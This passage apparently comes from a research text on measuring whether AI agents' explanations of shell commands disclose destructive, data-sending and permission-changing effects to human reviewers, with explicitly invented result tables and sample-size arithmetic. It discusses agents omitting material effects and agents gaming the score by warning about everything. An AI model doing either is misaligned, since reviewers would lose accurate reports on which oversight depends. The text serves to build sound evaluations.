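3. Run the command on a copy of the project in a sandbox, and record deleted and overwritten data, changed permissions and attempted connections. Two people who haven't read the explanation then decide which effects are material for this task and machine. They also decide what counts as one effect, such as a whole build folder.
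4. Have two other people match the statements in the explanation to the recorded effects. They mark each material effect as stated, mentioned with too little detail, or missing. For doubtful cases, someone who has read only the explanation can answer a question such as "Will the local database still exist afterwards?"
5. Calculate precision and recall for each kind of effect.

A language model could take over the matching once its matches agree with people's on a sample. This check is essential because the model judge that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich tested failed it.

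These invented results show why the last step separates the kinds of effect:

| Kind of effect | Material effects stated | Recall | Stated effects that occurred | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Destructive | 80 of 100 | 80% | 85 of 90 | 94% |
| Exfiltrating | 24 of 60 | 40% | 27 of 30 | 90% |
| Permission-changing | 10 of 40 | 25% | 12 of 12 | 100% |
| All | 114 of 200 | 57% | 124 of 132 | 94% |

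The explanations left out three-quarters of the permission changes, although everything they stated about permissions was true. The overall recall of 57 per cent does not show this. These figures count only effects marked "stated". Recall would be higher if the scorers also counted effects described in too little detail, so researchers should publish both versions of recall.

The test measures what explanations contain. Whether reviewers act on it is a matter for the experiment with complete and incomplete explanations proposed earlier.

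### A paired test

An agent might score well on dangerous commands by warning about everything. To detect this, researchers can prepare two versions of a project that differ only in the side effect and check whether the explanation changes. The safe twins that Wu and colleagues used to test approvers would work, and so would a harmless and a harmful Makefile for `make clean`.

If W is the share of explanations that warn about the dangerous effect, the score is:

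> Discrimination = W(dangerous version) − W(harmless version)

Suppose researchers test three agents on 100 pairs:

| Agent | Warnings, dangerous version | Warnings, harmless version | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always warns | 100 | 100 | 0 points |
| Never warns | 0 | 0 | 0 points |
| Usually checks the Makefile | 70 | 5 | 65 points |

The first agent has perfect recall for the dangerous effect, but a reviewer would learn no more from its warnings than from the second agent's lack of warnings. Researchers should still report both warning rates, because agents with different faults can get the same score. For example, 70 minus 5 and 95 minus 30 both equal 65.

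Models often word the same explanation differently on each attempt. A single changed sentence could therefore be due to chance, so each version needs several attempts.

The tester should also sort the results by what the agent could have found out. If the agent had opened the Makefile and still wrote "Remove the build files" for both versions, it explained the command badly. If it could have opened the file but didn't, it failed to check. Both count against the agent. But if a command downloads and runs a script, and the script's owner changes it after the agent has written the explanation, the agent can't tell the two versions apart. Identical explanations are then no evidence that it explained the command badly. The best it can do is to say in both cases that the script could change.

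Pairs of cases that the agent can't tell apart are still useful as a control. If its warnings consistently differ within a pair, something in the test, such as a file name or a date, probably reveals the answer.

Harmless commands that look dangerous make the test harder. Liu and colleagues collected 170 of them, including one that finds temporary files and passes them to `rm`. A good explanation would mention that the command deletes temporary files. A warning about a loss that doesn't occur, such as the deletion of the user's documents, would be false.

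### How many commands to test

Tests on prepared projects can show how well an agent explains dangerous commands, but not how often its explanations omit something in everyday work. To measure that, researchers have to sample real commands and record what each one does as it runs. Old session logs aren't enough, since the projects have usually changed by the time anyone reads the logs.

Dangerous commands are rare in such a sample. About 0.32 per cent of the tool calls that Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich examined matched patterns for irreversible commands. At that rate, 300 randomly chosen calls would include about one such command, and finding no omissions in them would tell us almost nothing about dangerous commands. To get 300 irreversible commands, researchers would need a much larger sample:

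> 300 / 0.003225 ≈ 93,000 calls

Suppose they collect these 300 commands and find no omissions. The true omission rate could still be above zero. If it is p, and the commands are independent of each other, the chance of finding no omissions is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

> (1 − p)³⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.01

Even if the test found no omissions, as many as about one explanation in 100 could still have one. That bound would be higher if many of the commands came from the same few projects, because their explanations would probably succeed or fail together.

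Checking 93,000 explanations at one minute each would take 1,550 hours. It makes more sense to search the calls for irreversible commands first and check 300 of those, which would take five hours. This is stratified sampling, which means dividing the calls into groups and drawing a chosen number from each. Uploads and permission changes should have their own groups. So should commands that run the project's own code, such as `make clean`, because a search for dangerous patterns can miss them. A final group should contain everything else, in case the other groups miss something.

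Rare groups are then overrepresented in the sample, so an overall rate has to weight each group by its true share of calls. Suppose explanations omit a material effect for 20 per cent of irreversible commands and 1 per cent of all other calls:

> 0.0032 × 20% + 0.9968 × 1% ≈ 1.06%

An omission rate for all commands combined can hide a high rate for irreversible ones, so researchers should report the rate for each group of commands separately. To support a claim such as "below 1 per cent", they need to test about 300 commands in each group the claim covers and find no omissions.
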